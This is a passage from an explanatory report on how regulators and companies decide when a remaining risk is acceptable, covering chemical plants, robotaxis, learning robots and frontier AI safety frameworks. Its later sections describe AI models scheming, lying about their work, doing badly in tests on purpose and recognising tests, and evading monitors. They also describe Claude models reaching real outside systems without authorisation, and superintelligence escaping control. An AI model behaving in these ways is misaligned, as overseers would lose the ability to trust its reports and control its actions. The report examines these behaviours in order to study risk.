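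When a decision does depend on the total, the people making it should ask how large an error would change their minds. If the risk to the woman downwind were ten times the company's estimate, it would be 1 in 20,000 a year. That is still half of HSE's limit for the public, so the plant could probably stay open, but a further safeguard would be worth ten times as much. A reactor licence that relied on an estimate of one accident in 1.6 million years would be harder to defend, because neither testing nor experience can rule out that the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Downer argues that governments should plan for an accident as well as try to prevent it. He would have them study how far the fallout could spread, prepare for evacuations on that scale, and reconsider whether to build several reactors on one site.

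## Remaining risk in self-driving cars, robots and other AI products

Many AI products do one defined job, which makes their remaining risk easier to judge than a reactor's. For example, people have driven cars on the same streets for a century and the police keep records of their crashes, so a regulator can ask whether a computer driver crashes less often than people do. The regulator still has to choose which human drivers to compare it with and decide whether fewer crashes overall are enough.

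### The "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without a driver. A statement of safety principles will guide that decision. Under the Act, the statement is meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

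The government published a draft of the statement, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June. It sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, which is higher than the level of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some people had asked for an even higher standard, but the government replied that nobody had defined one and that requiring one would delay vehicles that could save lives.

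The draft describes the standard mainly in terms of behaviour. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, responding safely to emergency services and driving only in conditions the vehicle can handle. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), by safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen, puts the British road death rate at about one per 192 million miles. At that rate, a trial fleet that drove 10 million miles a year would average one death every 19 years, so it would take decades to tell from its record whether it was safer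 than human drivers.

The government expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to make the roads safer overall. They probably will if they replace average drivers, but if people switch from trains to self-driving cars, road deaths could rise even if every car meets the standard. Tests of behaviour may also miss mistakes that human drivers seldom make. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person underneath it and pulled over, dragging them along.

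The consultation closed on 9 September. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

### How Waymo decides that its cars are ready

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet that runs robotaxis in several American cities. Federal regulators in the United States do not approve vehicles before release, although some states require permits for driverless ones. Waymo therefore makes much of the decision itself. Its standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", and it applies the standard to each new version of its software and hardware:

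1. Engineers break down the possible hazards into those of the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations.
2. They set acceptance criteria and test the new version against them.
3. The company approves the version only if the results satisfy its guidelines.
4. A safety case explains why this process is good enough, and Waymo has the process analysed independently.
5. After release, the company compares the fleet's crashes with those of human drivers, to check that the process works.

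Some of the tests compare the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, a benchmark close to the British standard. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The word "unreasonable" leaves as much to judgement as "tolerable" does. Waymo sets its own acceptance criteria and, like the chlorine company, gains from a lenient standard. The fifth step partly offsets this because outsiders can check the crash record.

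### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company reports how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which gives these approximate totals:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or is seriously injured | 58 | 3 | 95% |
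| Someone is injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A pedestrian is injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| A cyclist is injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The expected figures come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to account for the 32% of such crashes that people do not report to the police.

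These results cover ordinary streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. They do not report deaths separately because Waymo has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles, which would mean 3.7 deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's crashes had killed only two people over that distance, human drivers would have a 29% chance of doing at least as well by luck.

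The comparison is also with all human drivers in those areas, including drunk ones. The British draft would require a comparison with drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules. Waymo would probably pass that test too. Even if such drivers had only a third as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo would still have about 46% fewer than they would.

Koopman and Widen raise another difficulty, which they call a risk subsidy. New cars have safety features that many older ones lack, such as automatic emergency braking. A self-driving car could therefore look safer than average even if its computer drove worse than a person would in the same car. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. This suggests that newer safety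 features explain little of the difference.

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent check. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, studied crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not have to publish their mileage.

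Empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures in this comparison, because a crash cannot injure anyone inside them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%.

Empty miles matter more for the total number of crashes. If a car drives one empty mile for each mile with a passenger, its rate of injury crashes per mile with a passenger is 2 × 18%, or 36%, of the human rate. That is a 64% reduction instead of 82%, which is still a large improvement on a private car. But buses and trains are much safer than cars, so passengers who switch from them could increase the total.

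### Is a lower total enough?

Koopman thinks that a fall in total harm is necessary but not enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines self-driving cars cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with all the victims now being children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran a red light. He doubts that anyone would call this acceptable.

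His own standard is a set of separate requirements, and good performance on one cannot make up for failing another. The cars should do no more total harm than human drivers, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to, and avoid behaviour for which a person could lose their driving licence. Koopman and Widen point out that courts already treat human drivers this way, since saving 1,000 lives does not excuse someone from responsibility for a homicide.

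A less extreme example tests the requirement about groups. About 7,500 of the 40,000 people who die on American roads each year are pedestrians. Suppose a country with the same figures can choose between two kinds of self-driving car. The fast kind protects everyone inside vehicles but triples pedestrian deaths. The cautious kind leaves pedestrian deaths unchanged and prevents about half of all other road deaths.

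| | Pedestrian deaths | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 7,500 | 32,500 | 40,000 |
| Fast cars | 22,500 | 0 | 22,500 |
| Cautious cars | 7,500 | 16,500 | 24,000 |

Someone who counts only total deaths has to choose the fast cars, which save 1,500 more lives a year than the cautious ones. In a population of 340 million, the fast cars cut the average person's annual risk of dying on the roads from about 1 in 8,500 to 1 in 15,000. But for someone who walks everywhere, the risk rises from about 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 15,000. That person bears three times the risk so that others can travel more safely. Koopman's requirement favours the cautious cars, which save fewer lives but make no one worse off.

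If the cautious cars did not exist, the same requirement would rule out the fast ones and leave 17,500 more people to die each year. That is too many deaths to accept for the sake of an absolute rule, so Koopman's requirement works better as a strong presumption. A company that wants to shift risk onto pedestrians should have to show that it cannot make the cars safer for them and that the gain to others is very large. Koopman's argument also relies partly on how the public would react to the headlines, which is evidence of whether people would accept the risk but not of whether the risk is acceptable.

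His point about negligence is stronger, because the company can usually do something about it. If robotaxis halved road deaths but some of the remaining victims died because the software ran red lights, the fleet should be compared with the same fleet with its software fixed, not with human drivers. A company that knows about the fault and could correct it at reasonable cost has no excuse for leaving it, just as a plant operator can't justify a missing valve by pointing to the plant's good record.

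So far, Waymo's results do not show the shift of risk that Koopman fears. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen at least as much as injuries in general. Among the common types of injury crash, rear-end collisions fell the least, by 48%. However, the published totals have no separate figures for children or emergency workers, and they omit harm without a crash. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis by August 2023, and in many of them the cars got in the way of its crews.

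Past results are also only limited evidence that a new software update is safe. Cars that share one computer driver can all develop the same fault overnight, which does not happen with thousands of human drivers. This is another form of common-cause failure and a good reason to release each update to a few cars first.

### Europe's requirement and nuclear practice

The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of products. Its high-risk category includes some uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts. Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the risks until the remaining risk is judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must take measures in much the same order as in Guide 51, starting with design.

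The Act does not define "acceptable", as van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment*. The provider usually decides what is acceptable. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants overall but 6% of those with a disability. Article 9(5) requires the provider to consider whether that remaining risk is acceptable, but sets no limit on either figure and no rule for comparing them. Human recruiters could serve as a benchmark, but they may be just as unfair.

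The requirement was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It will not apply directly to self-driving cars, which the EU regulates mainly through its rules for approving vehicles.

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada set out a shared approach to AI based on existing nuclear safety principles. They pay most attention to how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without human control. An AI tool that suggests when to service a pump needs much less evidence of safety than one that could shut down a reactor.

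This approach suits a technology whose failure rate nobody can yet estimate well. If the chlorine company replaced its automatic shut-off system with an AI model, cautious engineers would assume that the model might fail every time. They would count only on the operator to stop the gas, and the expected frequency of a large release would rise from once in 10,000 years to once in 100 years. The company would therefore have to keep a conventional shut-off system and use the AI only as additional protection.

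### Recording who benefits and who bears the risk

Most consumer products have no such barriers, so providers still need a way to judge what is acceptable. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposed extending the safety case to ethics. The developer would have to argue, with evidence, that a system benefits the people it affects, does them no unjustified harm, respects their ability to run their own lives, and distributes benefits and risks fairly. A fifth principle, transparency, supports these four by letting others examine the system and the argument.

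The part about fairness fills the largest gap in Article 9(5). It requires a record of who benefits from the system and at whose cost, and of who bears the remaining risk and what they get in return. Porter and colleagues use a robotaxi service in a city centre as their example. Part of the record for such a service might look like this:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Convenient travel | Crashes, or being stranded |
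| Pedestrians and cyclists | Fewer crashes than with human drivers, if the record holds | Mistakes that a human driver would not make |
| People waiting for an ambulance | Little | Delay if a stopped robotaxi blocks the road |
| Bus passengers | None unless they switch | A worse service if the buses lose customers |

A crash rate would not include the last two groups. Once they are recorded, the company can respond, for example by giving emergency crews a way to move a stopped car.

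Porter and colleagues call a system ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to its use. This is close to Scanlon's contractualism and raises the same dispute about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects or by what happens to the victims. A developer arguing that its system is acceptable could leave out an inconvenient group, so Porter and colleagues want the people affected to help write and check each argument. Someone still has to decide which objections are reasonable.

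### Robots that keep learning

Van Lier and colleagues deal with a harder kind of product, robots that keep learning after they leave the factory and may set some of their own goals. A robot that learns its way around a kitchen could acquire skills its designers never tested. Many researchers hope to keep such systems safe through alignment, which means making the systems' goals and behaviour fit human values.

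*Acceptable Misalignment* argues that alignment can never be complete. People disagree about which values to include and who should choose them. Values also change, and engineers may be unable to build them into a machine with all their exceptions. Some robots will therefore sometimes act in ways that people do not want.

Every product leaves some residual risk, and even a closely aligned robot can still be unacceptable. A robot that behaves well in 9,999 out of 10,000 actions and performs 1,000 actions a day will misbehave about once every ten days. Whether a family should accept that depends on how much harm the misbehavior could cause, since dropping a baby is far worse than dropping a cup.

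Van Lier and colleagues would accept the remaining risk only on three conditions:

- *It is limited.* There are credible limits to the harm the robot can do, taking account of how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage can be repaired. A low probability does not make a catastrophic harm acceptable.
- *It is justified.* The people responsible can defend the risk in public, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress.
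- *The judgement is open to revision.* People can reassess the risk and change or stop the project as they learn more.

To meet these conditions, developers would introduce the robots in stages, as a social experiment. They would first make a robot's abilities and limits clear, then match it to suitable surroundings, evaluate what it learns in public places, and only then allow it into private homes.

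Van Lier and colleagues compare this to building a playground. Children are unpredictable and will sometimes fall, but a designer can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft so that a fall rarely does much harm. The comparison works well for physical limits. A robot that cannot move faster than half a metre per second hits a person with at most one-sixteenth of the energy it would have at two metres per second. Limiting its speed is inherently safer design, and it does not require anyone to predict the robot's learned behaviour.

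The playground comparison is weaker for the robot itself, because the robot is the source of the danger and it changes as it learns. A climbing frame stays as the inspector left it while children learn to use it. An accident-free test is evidence of a low accident rate only if the robot still behaves as it did during the test. Van Lier and colleagues illustrate why people must be able to revise a judgement with the example of hotter summers, which have made some play equipment hot enough to burn children. That change is slow and anyone can feel it, whereas a robot could learn a dangerous shortcut in one afternoon without its owner noticing.

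Playgrounds also differ from robots in who bears the risk. The children who may fall are the ones who enjoy climbing, and their parents can take them home. A care-home resident may have no say in whether a robot is used there, and a visitor may gain nothing from it.

The three conditions can still work for robots that keep learning, but they need to be stricter than they are for a playground. The limits on speed, force and permitted actions must be outside the part of the system that learns, so that the robot cannot learn to bypass them. Developers also need to test each new skill before letting a robot use it near people, much as Waymo tests each new version of its software. If a robot changes too fast to be tested this way, its owners cannot revise their judgement in time, and the developer should switch off its learning or keep it away from people.

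Even these limits require designers to know where a robot will work and what it will do. They can lower the speed of a robot that carries laundry, but a low speed does not stop the same robot from handing out the wrong medicine. The more uses a system has, the fewer limits its designers can set in advance, which is why general-purpose AI models are much harder to judge.

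## How developers of the most capable AI models accept a remaining risk

The developer of a laundry robot can limit its speed and decide which rooms it enters. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can't foresee everything that millions of users will ask of it, and cannot recall the model if somebody steals a copy. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, therefore base their precautions on what a model is able to do. Each has a written policy, called a frontier safety framework, and the policies follow much the same steps:

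1. The company lists a few ways in which a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as by helping somebody make a biological weapon.
2. For each one it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards.
3. It tests new models to see whether they have reached a threshold.
4. If a model has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft.
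5. Senior people judge whether the risk that remains is acceptable and approve the model or hold it back.

### The thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it could do any of the following:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage;
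- stand in for the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, one that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more;
- plausibly carry out sabotage, from a position of trust inside an organisation such as an AI company, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

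OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model could open entirely new routes, its capability is Critical, and OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has similar thresholds and adds one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

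### The decision to go ahead

None of the three companies sets a numerical limit for the risk that remains:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for going ahead | The risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case shows that the risks are down to a manageable level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
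| If competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards | No fixed duty to pause | May relax its safeguards, under conditions | Some measures are recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic made stronger commitments in earlier versions of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

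Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold (the last of the four), and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the danger is contained, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

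Most people expect a situation between these two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to. If it decides to go ahead largely because it would add little to the risk competitors already impose, its policy requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. The company must also acknowledge any significant risk that a model poses in absolute terms.

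OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. This last condition is easy to meet if the competitor has almost no safeguards, so the protection depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

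### Ability in place of risk

Ziosi and colleagues compared AI companies' practices with established risk management and found several differences. The most basic is that AI companies use a model's abilities as a stand-in for the probability and severity of harm.

Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000:

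10 × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.009 extra attacks a year

That is about one in 110 years. If only one group a year tries, it is one in 1,100 years, although the model is just as capable. The risk also depends on how many people an attack would kill and how often the company's filters would stop the group. A capability test measures none of these factors. Similarly, the COMAH thresholds for chlorine set the quantity at which a company's stricter duties begin, but they don't measure how likely the tank is to kill anyone.

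Safety margins are also often missing. A bridge builder who is unsure of the load makes the bridge stronger. Anthropic's early policy had a similar margin, meant to leave a sixfold gap in effective compute (a combined measure of computing power and efficiency) between a tested model and a dangerous one. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the gap should be. That was a fair objection to the sixfold figure, but engineers normally respond to such uncertainty with a larger margin. Anthropic instead adopted a general duty to show that models were far enough below the thresholds.

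Companies also tend to assess each risk separately without adding them up. Suppose "low" means a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe a year, and three companies each report four low risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 2.4%. Anthropic promises an overall assessment, but it states its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low", so readers can't add them up.

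Another difference is the baseline against which risk is measured. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A company that calculates its marginal risk, the risk its product adds to what already exists, may instead compare itself with competitors' latest models, a baseline that changes as new models come out. If each new release adds 10% to the existing risk, each increase looks modest, but ten releases make the risk 2.6 times as large.

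An AI company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. An airliner manufacturer has to meet a regulator's target, and Britain's nuclear operators have to argue that their plants are safe enough by the regulator's risk bands. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose the thresholds. Anthropic thinks this arrangement should end, and recommends in its policy that third parties decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

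### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed.

A company that signs must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it must define measurable tiers of risk and explain why it would accept a model in a given tier. It may base the tiers on the model's capabilities alone. It must include a safety margin that allows for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model. It must also judge the risks as a whole, and may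 go ahead only if it finds them acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

These rules fill the gaps in margins and totals, at least on paper, but they don't set the limit itself, because the developer still writes the acceptance criteria. Unlike a purely voluntary framework, they let the European Commission question those criteria and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission is thus closer to the inspector who reads the chlorine company's safety report than to the aviation authority that sets a target in advance.

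### From a test result to a risk

Developers increasingly use the term "safety case" for their argument that a model can be released. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that they have adopted the term but little of the method it refers to. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made from the first design onwards, and testing is one step among many. AI developers mostly begin a safety case when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. One published template bases the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support the claim.

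Feakins and colleagues propose that developers adopt more of the older practice. A company would identify its hazards early, name a risk owner who answers for each remaining risk, and keep a formal record of what that person has accepted. The EU code similarly requires companies to assign ownership of systemic risks to particular people. At Anthropic, the two executives who approve a risk report already have part of this role. A record for each hazard would go further by letting an investigator see later which assumption had failed and who had relied on it.

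Scheming illustrates the approach. A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, for example by lying about its work or deliberately doing badly in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against deception before it acted. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

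That is a large improvement, but a company has to know how often people will use the model before it can accept the remaining risk. At a rate of 1%, a million comparable tasks would still produce 10,000 cases. If use of the model grew tenfold after the training, there would be as many cases as before it.

Nor are 10,000 cases yet a risk, because most may do no harm. Suppose a monitoring system catches 95% of them, and 1 in 1,000 of the rest causes serious damage:

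1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.5 serious incidents

A risk owner could decide whether to accept one serious incident in every two million tasks. However, the hardest factors to estimate are the chance that a model escapes the monitor and the chance that it does serious damage. These may be linked, because a model that schemes skilfully is more likely to do both.

The first factor is also uncertain. The tests are designed to tempt models to misbehave, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower than 1%. It could also be higher, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave better. OpenAI and Apollo found that their training made o3 more likely to mention that it was being tested, and that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes checks the company uses alongside fixed tests, including monitoring during training and everyday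 use, simulated deployments, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Incidents at Anthropic show how much the choice of comparable tasks matters. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth was in records they had missed. A wider scan of 481 million records found no others as serious.

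The first search gives a rate of 1 in 47,000 and the last gives 1 in 120 million. The last rate is lower only because most of the records in that search came from situations in which Claude had little or no chance to break into anything. A risk owner who recorded the risk as 1 in 120 million would have accepted a far larger risk than that.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument

Anthropic published its second assessment of its own models in August 2026. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal website ai.rud.is.

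The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has several layers. Its main claims are that:

- the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly;
- the misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely;
- if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

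These layers could fail together, like the barriers at a chemical plant. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being good at covert action, a 10% chance of having hidden dangerous goals, and a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3%. But a model that is good at covert action could also hide its goals during testing and avoid the monitors. If this skill raised the other two chances to 30% and 80%, the combined chance would be 2.4%, eight times as high.

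The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well.

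They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples, which Anthropic left out of the public version, that made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is "low" matters more than the agreement itself. In its policy, Anthropic expects early safety arguments to rely heavily on what models cannot do, and later ones to need evidence from monitoring, restrictions and the models' own tendencies. METR found this later kind of evidence inadequate. Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, so the best evidence for a "low" rating weakens with each generation, and the other evidence is not yet strong enough to replace it.

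Anthropic had conceded some of this in advance. In August it listed among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow. It also disclosed its own lapses. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including AI agents with access to sensitive resources that ran without monitoring or restrictions. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic revealed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. Any earlier judgement of the remaining risk had relied on that filter, much as the operators at Three Mile Island relied on emergency pumps whose valves somebody had closed.

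### How independent is the check?

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. Anthropic has since offered METR more access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that on 15 October Anthropic announced it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

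*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that this kind of arrangement would not be enough because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the plan to regulators placing supervisors inside banks, but the comparison fails on the most important point because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Still, METR's published criticism is evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic in public.

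Its next assessment, in November, concerned the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had stated in its public report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

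A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress as crossing the threshold if automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling researchers' output may speed up progress by less than a factor of 2. Still, an engineer who calculated a load of 1.97 tonnes on a beam with a 2-tonne limit would not call the beam safe without knowing the margin of error.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public cannot easily check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said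 it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

This is a reasonable motive, but the policy gives Anthropic considerable control over when it must accept outside scrutiny. A full external review is required only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Anthropic has revised the definition of that threshold twice since February. The latest revision, in July, ruled that AI-driven research would not count if other factors offset it and overall progress stayed level. Each revision may have been sensible, but a limit that the company redefines as its models approach it is a weaker constraint than one it cannot change.

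### The case for thresholds and marginal risk

Developers can defend thresholds as the best tool available. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, but a company can test whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work before selling it. With a threshold, staff also know in advance what will require action, which makes it harder to ignore than a general promise to be careful. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, described earlier, is evidence that a failed test can stop a launch. Amodei has cited Anthropic's strict filters on its models' biological knowledge and its decision to delay its Mythos model as costly precautions.

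The developers' argument about marginal risk is that the public cares about the total danger from AI, whichever company it comes from. They argue that if a careful developer pauses and the others do not, the public faces nearly the same danger and the careful developer loses its influence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises the standard for everyone by showing that safer methods are practical. He said this works much better if the company is at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the February changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

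The argument is partly right. Germany's early reactor closures caused deaths because coal replaced much of the lost power, and a pause by one AI company could similarly move its customers to a more dangerous product.

Critics doubt that the companies can be trusted to apply their own safety policies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. They might have joined the company or publicly supported it because it had promised to pause. If a company can withdraw that promise once competition makes pausing expensive, the promise gives little protection in the situation people wanted it for.

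The reasoning also fails when everyone uses it. Suppose ten companies each create an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, for a combined chance of about 9.6%. Any one of them can truthfully say that if it stopped, the combined chance would fall only to about 8.6%, so it adds less than one percentage point. If all ten find that persuasive, all ten continue. The woman downwind of six small chlorine plants has the same problem, because each plant adds only a small risk but she is exposed to all six.

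Even the one percentage point may be too low. It rests on the assumption that the other nine companies would behave the same way without the tenth. A leading company attracts investment to the field, shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. It may also improve their safety practices, as Amodei hopes. Both effects are real, though nobody has measured them well, and a company that counts only the safety improvements will underestimate the risk it adds.

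Marginal risk is therefore relevant when a company decides whether to stay in the market, but it is a poor reason to leave out a safeguard that the company could add without falling behind. Anthropic could have found the gap in its filter sooner regardless of what its competitors were doing, and closing it would not have let them take the lead. Precautions of that kind should be held to the same standard as those of the chlorine company, which cannot excuse a missing valve by pointing to a less safe plant nearby.

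## Whether a risk of human extinction from AI could be acceptable

When regulators set risk limits for reactors and chemical plants, they assume that nearly everyone will survive even the worst accident. Many AI researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could escape control and kill everyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has proposed a limit for this risk. Some insiders estimate that the risk is about a million times higher than his limit.

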